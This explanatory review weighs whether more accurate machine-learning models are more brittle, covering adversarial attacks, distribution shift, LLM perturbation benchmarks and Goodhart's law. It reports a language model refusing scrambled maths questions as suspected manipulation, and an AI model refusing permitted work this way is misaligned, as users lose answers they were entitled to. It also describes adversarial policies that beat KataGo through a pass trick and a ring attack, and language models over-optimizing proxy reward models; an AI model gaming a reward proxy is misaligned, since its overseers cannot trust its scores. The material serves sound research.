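The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Yang and colleagues show that a classifier could be both accurate and robust on these images at the usual attack sizes. Tsipras and colleagues had already conceded that a perfect classifier might exist for a given collection, but argued that current networks could still get their accuracy from weak features. The results on CIFAR-10 fit both positions. Neither paper deals with natural shift, since both start with images from the same source and alter them slightly. A network that withstands tiny changes to every pixel could still fail on scans from another hospital.

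How often a perturbation changes a classifier's answers also matters. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, gives a formula for classifiers that favor no class. With two equally common classes, and a perturbation that is as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one, accuracy after the perturbation is

$$\tilde{A} = A S + (1-A)(1-S)$$

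where $A$ is ordinary accuracy and $S$ is the share of answers that stay the same. Suppose a perturbation leaves 90% of answers unchanged. Raising ordinary accuracy from 90% to 95% then raises accuracy after the perturbation from 82% to about 86%. If only 20% of answers stay the same, the same improvement lowers it from 26% to 23%. Under these assumptions, greater accuracy is a disadvantage only if more than half of the answers change. A strong attack can do that, but mild blur or noise usually changes far fewer. The calculation holds $S$ fixed, however, and training that raises accuracy may also change how stable the answers are.

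### A superhuman Go program that loses to amateurs' victims

The board game Go offers a test of these ideas in a highly optimized system. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing millions of games against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and with enough search it plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs specifically to beat it.

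Each attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies. The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker against the protected version.

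The second attacker found a more serious weakness. It let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then surrounded the ring, which KataGo failed to protect from capture. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, and was trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It lost to amateurs but beat KataGo by exploiting this one flaw. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

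Extra search reduced KataGo's losses only slowly and did not remove the weakness. The attacker won about 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, and still won 72% when KataGo used 10 million, roughly 2,400 times as many.

Tsipras and colleagues' theorem can't explain this failure. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go has no fundamental conflict between playing well and being hard to exploit, because a perfect player would do both. They also expected Go to be a favorable case for defence, since an attacker can make only legal moves and beginners can easily learn to counter the ring attack. They tested three defences by training new attackers against each one.

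KataGo's developer had already tried the first defence, starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from ring positions and later raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. For the second, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

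| Defence | New attack | KataGo-style program's search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | Gets the program to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
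| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Practice from ring positions stopped the original attacker completely, and the long-ring attack won only 4% of games against the nine-round version when that program used 4,096 search steps. But a defence against one attack protected poorly against its variations. People find the rings in these attacks similar and about equally easy to counter, so the programs had apparently learned to recognize particular rings rather than rings in general.

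*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Adversarial training cut successful attacks on the network's weakest point from 36,610 to 1,339, but also lowered its ordinary accuracy from about 96% to 94.5%. A newly trained attacker then succeeded mostly by exploiting a different weak point.

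These results establish the first claim for Go, because KataGo was very strong against ordinary opponents but played much worse against an unfamiliar kind. They don't show that making KataGo stronger made it more vulnerable, since the researchers didn't compare how stronger and weaker versions fared against equally capable attackers trained to beat each one.

Some evidence counts against that explanation. The ring attack also worked, without further training, against other superhuman programs. These included ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, which KataGo had beaten, so weaker programs had the same flaw. Changing the network design didn't remove it either, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes it. A program that practises only against copies of itself may seldom encounter a ring attack, so it has little opportunity to learn a defence, and more games of the same kind would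 not necessarily help.

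## Do more accurate models cope better when the data change?

The Go experiments couldn't show whether stronger programs are more fragile, because nobody compared many versions of different strength under the same conditions. Researchers have made that comparison for image classifiers, using thousands of models. It is the most direct test of the second claim, that higher accuracy on data like the training data does not carry over to different data. The claim was false on most of the data sets they used.

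### Thousands of models on one line

Recht and colleagues (2019) re-created the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets with new photographs, closely following the original procedures. The small differences that remained were enough to lower accuracy substantially, but a model's accuracy on the original test set predicted its accuracy on the new one almost perfectly.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how far this pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbors, which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures, to recent neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-back pictures from the training source against its accuracy on pictures from a second source. The points often fell close to a straight line after they stretched both scales with $\Phi^{-1}$, the function Baek and colleagues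 later used for agreement between models. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores on the second source that the line accounts for.

| Training data | What changes in the outside test | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Re-created test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Re-created test set (ImageNetV2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures from another collection (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
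| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-drawn objects (YCB) | Lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam), after pretraining on ImageNet | Camera location | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam), from scratch | Camera location | 63 | 0.536 |

When researchers plotted models' accuracy on changed data against their accuracy on familiar data, old and new methods fell on the same line. On CIFAR-10, so did networks of different sizes, networks that the researchers stopped training early, and networks trained on as little as 1% of the usual data. These changes only moved a model along the line, so those that raised its accuracy on familiar data also raised it on changed data.

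However, the line isn't the one where models score equally on the old and new data. Most models lost accuracy on the new data, so the first claim holds even where the second fails.

Existing theory didn't predict anything so regular. The standard guarantee limits the gap between a model's two accuracies to the distance between the two data sources:

$$|A_{\text{in}} - A_{\text{out}}| \le d$$

If $d$ is 0.3, a model with 90% accuracy on data like its training data could have anywhere from 60% to 100% accuracy on unfamiliar data. A model that is more accurate on the familiar data could therefore do worse on the unfamiliar data than a less accurate model, and the rule would still hold.

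### Effective robustness

Once there is a line, one can ask whether a particular model does better than the line predicts. This is the model's effective robustness:

$$\rho = A_{\text{out}} - \Phi\bigl(a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{in}}) + b\bigr)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the line, and $\Phi$ undoes the stretching. Suppose $a$ is 0.7 and $b$ is 0.

| Accuracy inside | Accuracy outside, according to the line | Points lost | Errors grow by a factor of |
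|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 | 5.2 |

A model that scores 95% inside and 91% outside has an effective robustness of 91 − 87.5 = 3.5 points. Another that scores 99% inside and 94% outside has an effective robustness of −0.8 points, although it is more accurate in both settings. Effective robustness therefore shows whether a training method has done anything beyond raising accuracy, but not which model to choose.

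Models lower in the table lose fewer points of accuracy, but their error rates grow by a larger factor, so which models cope better again depends on the measure used.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why the points form a line. It assumes two classes of data, each a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction, and a classifier that separates them with a flat boundary halfway between. If each cloud's centre is a distance $m$ from the boundary, accuracy is $\Phi(m/\sigma)$. The data then change in three ways: the centres move closer together by a factor $\alpha$, the spread grows by a factor $\gamma$, and the two centres also shift in opposite directions chosen at random.

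With thousands of features, a random direction is almost certain to run nearly parallel to the boundary, so the last change hardly affects accuracy. The new accuracy is then about $\Phi(\alpha m/\gamma\sigma)$, which gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{out}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{in}})$$

This is a straight line on the stretched scale, with the same slope for every classifier. If $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $\gamma$ is 1, it gives the numbers in the table above.

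The result assumes that the direction of the change is unrelated to the classifier. An adversary who knows the classifier can choose the direction that lowers its accuracy most, and the linear relationship then disappears. A natural change that reverses a cue, as in the cows and camels example, could have the same effect.

### Where the line breaks

The clearest exception in the study is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue samples in which a model has to find tumors. The outside test uses samples from a hospital absent from training, where staff stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models that scored 95% at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the variation. This is an extreme case of underspecification, and a new hospital could hardly predict a model's accuracy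 on its own samples from the model's score at the familiar hospitals.

Adding random noise to each pixel independently also weakened the linear trend, reducing $R^2$ to 0.44, although the trend had held under fog. In photographs, neighboring pixels tend to have similar values, but independent noise lacks this pattern. When Miller and colleagues added noise with the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. This fits their theory, which assumes that the spread of the data grows by the same proportion in every direction.

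Even where accuracy on ordinary data tracks accuracy on changed data, the relationship may not help anyone choose between similar models. In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared 3,000 vision transformer designs on eight sets of altered or unusual images. The designs' accuracies differed by an average of 1.39 points on ordinary images, but by 3.80 points on the other sets and by up to 11.85 points on one of them. The researchers conclude that accuracy on ordinary images is not a very good indicator of accuracy on altered or unusual ones.

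That conclusion is compatible with the straight line. Suppose that models scatter by two points around a line. The scatter hardly matters when one model is 20 points more accurate than another on familiar data, but with a gap of half a point, it largely determines which does better on unfamiliar data. Developers often choose among finalists with nearly equal test scores, which are then a poor guide to accuracy on unfamiliar data. The 3,000 results from Ho and colleagues are also far from independent, because the designs came from just three parent networks and shared their weights. Among the design features in the study, the width of a network's internal representation was generally the best predictor of accuracy on unfamiliar data.

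### A tradeoff that selection can hide

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies, because of how they selected their models, missed cases in which accuracy falls on unfamiliar data as it rises on data similar to the training data.

In an invented example, two networks each go through the training data ten times, and a researcher records their scores after the third and last passes.

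| | After 3 passes: inside, outside | After 10 passes: inside, outside |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 94%, 80% | 95%, 76% |
| Network B | 96%, 84% | 97%, 80% |

As training continues, both networks gain one point inside and lose four outside. A researcher who keeps the version of each network with the best inside score keeps only the versions in the right-hand column. There, network B scores higher than network A both inside and outside, so the plot shows that greater accuracy goes with greater robustness. The plot omits the version that does best outside, which is B after three passes.

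Teney and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Camelyon17 dataset. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training, and retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with slightly higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one. When the researchers plotted all the networks together and kept only the versions retrained for ten passes, the downward trends disappeared. The points formed a vertical line, because accuracy was similar at the familiar hospitals but varied widely at the new one. Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same vertical pattern in an earlier large study, and had found no tradeoff.

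The models differed very little in accuracy on data like the training data, so the researchers also used a method that produces a wider range of models. It trains 24 copies of the last layer at once and penalizes them for relying on the same features. Among these copies, accuracy on changed data rose with accuracy on data like the training data up to a point, then fell.

Four of five further data sets showed an inverse relationship, to varying degrees, between performance on data like the training data and performance on changed data. The tradeoff was clear on scientific papers from later years and on Waterbirds, where the best point to stop training was different for the two kinds of data.

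These results show that the inverse relationship exists, but not how common it is. Waterbirds is hardly "real-world" data, since its makers designed the backgrounds to mislead, and developers wouldn't normally produce models like the 24 copies. The papers and the tissue samples are better evidence, because nobody designed those shifts to defeat a classifier. However rare the tradeoff is, researchers who keep only the models with the best inside scores can't find models that score somewhat lower inside but better elsewhere.

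### Do the test sets contain the right shifts?

Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the data sets that show the straight line test the right kind of shift. Teney and colleagues discuss an earlier explanation of the line, which is that the usual test sets contain only mild shifts.

In the cows and camels example, a model that follows the background is right 95% of the time in training conditions, and a model that follows the shape is right 90% of the time. If the background gives the right answer in 92% of photographs in a new collection, and the shape still does in 90%, a plot would show the background model ahead in both places. If the background is right in only 85% of the new photographs, the shape model is more accurate there. A test set can therefore show the harm of relying on a shortcut only if the shortcut becomes less reliable there than the better cue.

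A re-created test set is unlikely to do this, because its makers try to keep everything the same. Its straight line is therefore weak evidence about how models will perform at a hospital with another scanner. But more accurate models also tended to do better on satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, so the mildness of the change can't explain every case.

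O’Shea-Wheller and Murray argue in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (2026) that claims about how well models transfer are often misleading, because no test set can cover all the distances, angles, backgrounds and species that a camera in the wild will record. They cite a 2020 study of a network trained on more than three million camera-trap images from 18 American studies. The network was right about 97% of the time on images like those in its training data, but its accuracy fell to as low as 36% on other collections from the same region.

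This strongly supports the first claim, and it shows that a large and varied training set doesn't guarantee that a model will cope when the data change. It doesn't test the second claim, which requires comparing several networks. Miller and colleagues compared networks on the iWildCam photographs and found that more accurate ones usually did better at new camera locations, at least among those pretrained on ImageNet.

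O'Shea-Wheller and Murray go further, writing that standard scores may be "entirely decoupled or even inversely related to true error rates". In the study they cite for this, the models with the best scores for tracking the posture of birds in a flock weren't the most accurate when people checked the results by hand. That is a fault in the measure, which can occur without any change in the data. Their practical conclusion, that the only true test for a particular use is a test on data from that use, doesn't depend on this fault.

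### Why CLIP was above the line

All the models on a line were trained on data from the same source. Models also trained on other data sometimes fall off that line. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet for three tasks. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, the networks were more accurate on both the original and the changed data but stayed on the old line. On the wildlife photographs, they formed a different line. The researchers suggest that this is because ImageNet shows animals from many viewpoints, which would help with photographs from a new camera, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly overhead.

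They also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 pictures without fine-tuning, restricting the answers to the relevant classes. These networks were above the line, and their scores on the original and re-created pictures were closer together. This makes sense, since the networks had been trained on neither source. They still did somewhat worse on the re-created pictures, though people do about equally well on both. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on the original source, and part from something that makes the new pictures harder for current methods but not for people.

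CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, also needs no labelled examples from the task. It learned from pictures and captions on the web, and it can classify a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class. In the CIFAR-10 test, two CLIP models were slightly above the line, but below the ImageNet networks that also hadn't been fine-tuned.

Two explanations for CLIP's better performance lead to different expectations about truly new data. The first is that CLIP never learned the shortcuts peculiar to the task's own training pictures. The ImageNet networks had the same advantage, which supports this explanation. The second is that CLIP's web-scale data already included pictures like those in the outside test, so it was not really an outside test for CLIP. For example, a sketch of a dog is unfamiliar to a network trained only on photographs, but probably not to one trained on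 a large part of the web.

The second explanation is compatible with the theory behind the line. The theory assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the model, but this assumption can fail when extra training data contain information about that direction. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of "in-distribution" changes once a model has learned from a third source.

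To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to remove everything resembling the test pictures from the web data, retrain CLIP and see how much of its advantage remains. The result would help predict how CLIP will handle kinds of pictures that are missing from the web, because its advantage won't extend to them if it comes from having seen similar pictures. People who only want to classify sketches don't need the answer, since a model that has seen many sketches will work for them either way.

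### Altered problems for language models

This difficulty is worse with language models, which learn from so much text that it is hard to find a question that wasn't in their training data in some form. One solution is to change the details of known problems but keep the reasoning the same. GSM-Symbolic, a test of this kind from 2024, turns school mathematics problems into templates. In one version, a cook might peel 5 onions a minute and fry 20 every 6 minutes, so 100 onions take 20 + 30 = 50 minutes. Another version might use 120 clams, with rates of 12 a minute and 40 every 17 minutes, which gives 10 + 51 = 61 minutes. A model that has learned the method should solve both.

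Models of that period often failed such tests. Adding one clause that seemed relevant but wasn't could lower accuracy by up to 65%, according to a summary in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026). For her own study, Golsefid expanded the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 variants and gave them to four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were no longer new. The stronger models coped well with rewording, misspellings and changes of layout.

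When a question rested on an impossible premise, all four models tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing out the problem. When Golsefid added instructions that conflicted with the task, each model's accuracy fell below 80% of its normal level. The second result is harder to interpret because the test counts only the answer to the original problem as correct, but some users who add an instruction want the model to follow it.

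*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder problems. It altered questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words, writing the text in a zigzag across a grid, or mixing two problems together word by word. When an alteration needed decoding, the prompt explained the rule.

| Model | Average fall in accuracy |
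|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Most of Claude's fall came from refusals. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model. A refusal also leaves the user without an answer, but it is a different fault from the one the test was meant to measure.

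The open models Qwen3 and Nemotron had scored well on the original questions, so it was hard to predict from those scores that they would do worse on the altered ones. As with the vision transformers, when many models score near the top of a test, the differences between them are too small to predict which will cope with a change. However, the altered questions take more work to solve, and the researchers counted an answer as wrong if it reached a length limit. Some of the fall in scores may therefore be due to longer solutions rather than brittle reasoning.

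To avoid this complication, Golikov and colleagues also gave models several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last answer. The open models still became less accurate, regardless of size.

Success rates can fall sharply on particular problems even when the average falls only slightly. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from olympiad mathematics. GPT-5.2's success rate on one problem fell from 100% to 60% after the researchers reworded it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's on another fell from 60% to 30% after they added typing errors. The researchers chose these examples to show that their alterations can work, so we can't infer from them how often such falls occur. The rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts per version. If so, the fall from six successes to three could easily be due to chance.

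Random alterations can also miss the worst cases. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for difficult versions of a problem instead of sampling versions at random. They judged difficulty by how far a model's internal state while answering was from its states when it answered the same template correctly. They changed one name or number at a time and kept the most difficult versions. Accuracy fell up to five times as much as it did with random versions.

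That experiment used older models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families, and newer models may do better. Some of the difficulty was arithmetic, because the moderately difficult versions of one problem typically led to small calculation errors. Random sampling better estimates how often an ordinary user will see a failure. The search is more relevant if a single failure would be serious, or if someone may deliberately look for one.

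## Does training the same model harder make it more brittle?

The most direct way to test the third claim, that raising accuracy lowers performance elsewhere, is to take one model, vary only how hard or by what method developers optimize it, and check whether it gets worse at what they want. Teney and colleagues did this when they found networks that lost accuracy at a new hospital as training continued. Most other evidence of this kind comes from cases where developers optimize a proxy, a measure that stands in for the real goal.

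### The strong version of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its usual wording. Under this law, optimizing the measure might merely stop improving the outcome it stands for. *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2022) proposes a strong version, in which further optimization eventually makes that outcome worse, and can leave it much worse than if nobody had optimized anything.

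His main example is overfitting. As a developer keeps training a network on a fixed set of examples, its error on those examples keeps falling, while its error on new examples stops falling and then rises. The new examples come from the same source as the training data, so an ordinary test reveals the problem, and it isn't brittleness in the usual sense. Developers usually respond with early stopping, ending training when the loss on held-back examples starts to rise. That doesn't protect against a decline that occurs only on data from elsewhere, such as the new hospital.

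Sohl-Dickstein calls the strong version extremely general in machine learning, but his demonstration includes an exception. He fitted three models to the same ten points. The one with four parameters (adjustable numbers) missed the points slightly but gave a smooth curve. The one with ten parameters passed through every point, but only by swinging to extreme values elsewhere. It resembles the town that specialized in fires, because doing better in one place made it worse in others. The model with 10,000 parameters had enough capacity to pass through every point and stay smooth.

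### Rare, large errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that whether the goal gets worse depends on how often the measure is badly wrong. They write the measure as the goal plus an error,

$$M = G + \xi$$

and treat optimization as selection, in which someone keeps only the options with the highest $M$. They call Goodhart's law weak if further selection is useless for the goal, and strong if it is harmful.

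Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is independent of it. The table compares two kinds of error. The first is exponential, with an average of 0.1, and exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-10x}$. The second follows a power law and exceeds any $x$ above 0.1 with probability $(0.1/x)^4$. The power-law error varies less overall but is much more likely to be very large.

| Options kept | Average goal, exponential error | Average goal, power-law error |
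|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top one in 30 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Top one in 34,000 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Top one in 3.9 million | 0.90 | 0.57 |

With the exponential error, the average goal rises to 0.90 and stays there. With the power-law error, it rises above 0.90 and then falls, because an option with an extremely high measure almost certainly has a huge error, and a huge error can occur with any value of the goal. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the average goal keeps rising.

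El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how strictly to select when errors have thick tails, meaning that very large errors are relatively common. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, they suggest keeping at least the top 14%. This seems too cautious for the power-law example, where the correlation is almost 0.99 but narrowing the selection from the top 16% to the top 3% still raises the average value of the goal from 0.91 to 0.95.

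In the power-law example, the average goal value falls back toward 0.5 but never below it. When the error is independent of the goal, an option with a higher goal value is always at least as likely to pass a given threshold as one with a lower value. Strict selection can therefore lose its earlier gains, but it can't do worse than choosing at random unless the error depends on the goal.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* thinks independence is implausible anyway, because a measure can be accurate in ordinary conditions and unrelated to the goal in others. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a worst case in which large errors are most common among the worst options. Maximizing the measure then lowers the goal's value without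 limit, even though the error averages zero for every value of the goal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied two cases in which the goal and the error depend on each other. In the first, both follow bell curves. Let $a$ be the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. Among options whose measure exceeds a high threshold $m$, the average goal is about

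$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

The numerator is the covariance between the goal and the measure, which is always positive when the goal varies more than the error. If the covariance is positive, stricter selection keeps improving the goal.

In the second case, the goal averages 1 and can't fall below 0, the error follows a power law, and large errors occur mostly where the goal is small. Once selection is strict enough, the average goal roughly equals the share of options kept. With one choice of settings, keeping one option in 10,000 reduces the average goal from 1 to about 0.0001. These are mathematical examples, and Majka and El-Mhamdi note that researchers still need to find out how common thick tails are in real applications.

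### Optimizing against a reward model

Developers of language models rarely have a formula for a good answer, so they ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then optimize the language model to score highly on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as this optimization continues.

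Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they used most of these choices to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy in one of two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that the proxy gives its answers higher scores.

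They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which is zero if the optimized model gives the same answers as the original with the same probabilities, and grows as the two diverge. For best-of-$n$ sampling it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ for its square root, the gold score was close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

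where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. A score of 0 is the original model's average, and one unit is a standard deviation. The best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The table uses the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, which give a peak of 1 at $d = 2$.

| Answers to choose from | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
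| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The experiments stopped at 60,000 answers, but with more than about 24 million, the choice would be worse than the model's first answer, as in the strong version of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it successfully predicted the rest, which is good evidence that it isn't just a curve fitted after the fact.

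Larger proxies and more comparisons generally gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. The size of the language model mattered less. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between their proxy and gold scores. In this test, the more capable model wasn't more prone to over-optimization, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

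Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the reward model's poor performance on unfamiliar answers. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the reward model may learn to score length. The language model then writes longer and longer answers, until they exceed any in that data and the extra length stops helping. Optimization itself causes this distribution shift, because it changes the answers that the reward model has to judge. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, but they could rule out the simplest alternative, that the proxy score is just the gold score plus independent bell-curve noise. In that case, the gold score would never fall.

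The gold model is an imperfect substitute for people. One question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer chosen as the best of ten was "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. The one chosen from 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34. The one chosen from 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55, more than the correct answer. The formulas describe average agreement with the gold model, itself a reward model, over many questions, not agreement with people.

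These experiments support part of the third claim. More optimization made the same system worse by the standard its developers cared about. But because the questions didn't change, the experiments don't show that the system became worse at handling new kinds of question.

### Later tests of over-optimization

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. The formula related the KL divergence to how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the data set, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length during training didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it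 worse. Over-optimization can therefore occur without a separate reward model, and answer length isn't its only cause. However, GPT-4 stood in for human judges.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a given amount of preference data can support optimization. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest gold score that optimization reached increased in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The value of $\sqrt{\ln M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as the data increase 500-fold. The pattern held even when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

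The slow growth is more certain than the exact formula, because $\ln M$ fitted the smallest proxy about as well as $\sqrt{\ln M}$ did. The researchers also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model, and they used no human preferences.

They also derived an upper limit on the improvement. In their model, if the policy, meaning the optimized system, has a KL divergence of at most $K$, its average gain satisfies

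$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of gold scores and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The number of comparisons sets a ceiling that no amount of optimization can exceed. If $p$ is 1%, for example, 300,000 comparisons support a $K$ of about 8.7, and 600 support only about 2.6.

Under this limit, gains must level off, but the gold score need not fall. The proof uses an ideal proxy, which gives each answer its expected gold score given the comparisons. With that proxy, a policy's average gold score always equals its average proxy score, so raising one raises the other. A lack of data alone therefore doesn't make optimization harmful. The gold score falls only if the proxy gives some answers higher scores than the data justify and optimization favors those answers.

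One way to correct such mistakes is to collect new comparisons of the optimized model's answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \ln k$ under reinforcement learning. They assume, without testing it, that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round.

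### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Researchers can test how a change in data affects a fine-tuned network by measuring its accuracy both on data like the fine-tuning data and on data from other sources.

In *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared adjusting every weight in a pretrained network with adjusting only the last layer of the same network. Adjusting every weight tended to give higher accuracy on data similar to the fine-tuning data but lower accuracy on data that differed from it, especially when the pretrained features were good and the difference was large.

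One explanation for why fine-tuning can make a model more brittle is that the last layer starts with random weights and so makes large errors. Training reduces these errors partly by changing the earlier layers, which alters the features of inputs like those in the fine-tuning data more than the features of other inputs. The last layer then adapts to the altered features and works less well on the other inputs.

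This is strong evidence for the third claim, because both networks began with the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples. But Kumar and colleagues reduced the damage by training the last layer first and then adjusting the whole network, which avoids the large early errors. And when Miller and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 and satellite images, accuracy rose on both the original and the changed data.

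Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models*, tried a different remedy on networks such as CLIP. They averaged each weight's value before fine-tuning with its value afterward:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the original network, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. Values in between recovered much of the accuracy on changed data that was lost in fine-tuning, while keeping most or all of the improvement on the target task.

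This counts against a strict tradeoff between the two kinds of accuracy. Suppose fine-tuning raises a network's accuracy from 70% to 85% on the target task and lowers it from 65% to 60% elsewhere. If the tradeoff were strict, any network that scored 85% on the task could score at most 60% elsewhere. If the averaged network scores 85% on the task and 66% elsewhere, then high accuracy on the task didn't require the loss that fine-tuning caused.

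### Confidence during training

A model can also become more confident in its wrong answers as training continues. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, using a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it for 5,000 steps to tell whether strings of up to 16 bits contained an odd number of ones, saved a copy every 100 steps, and tested each copy on new short strings and on strings of 128 bits.

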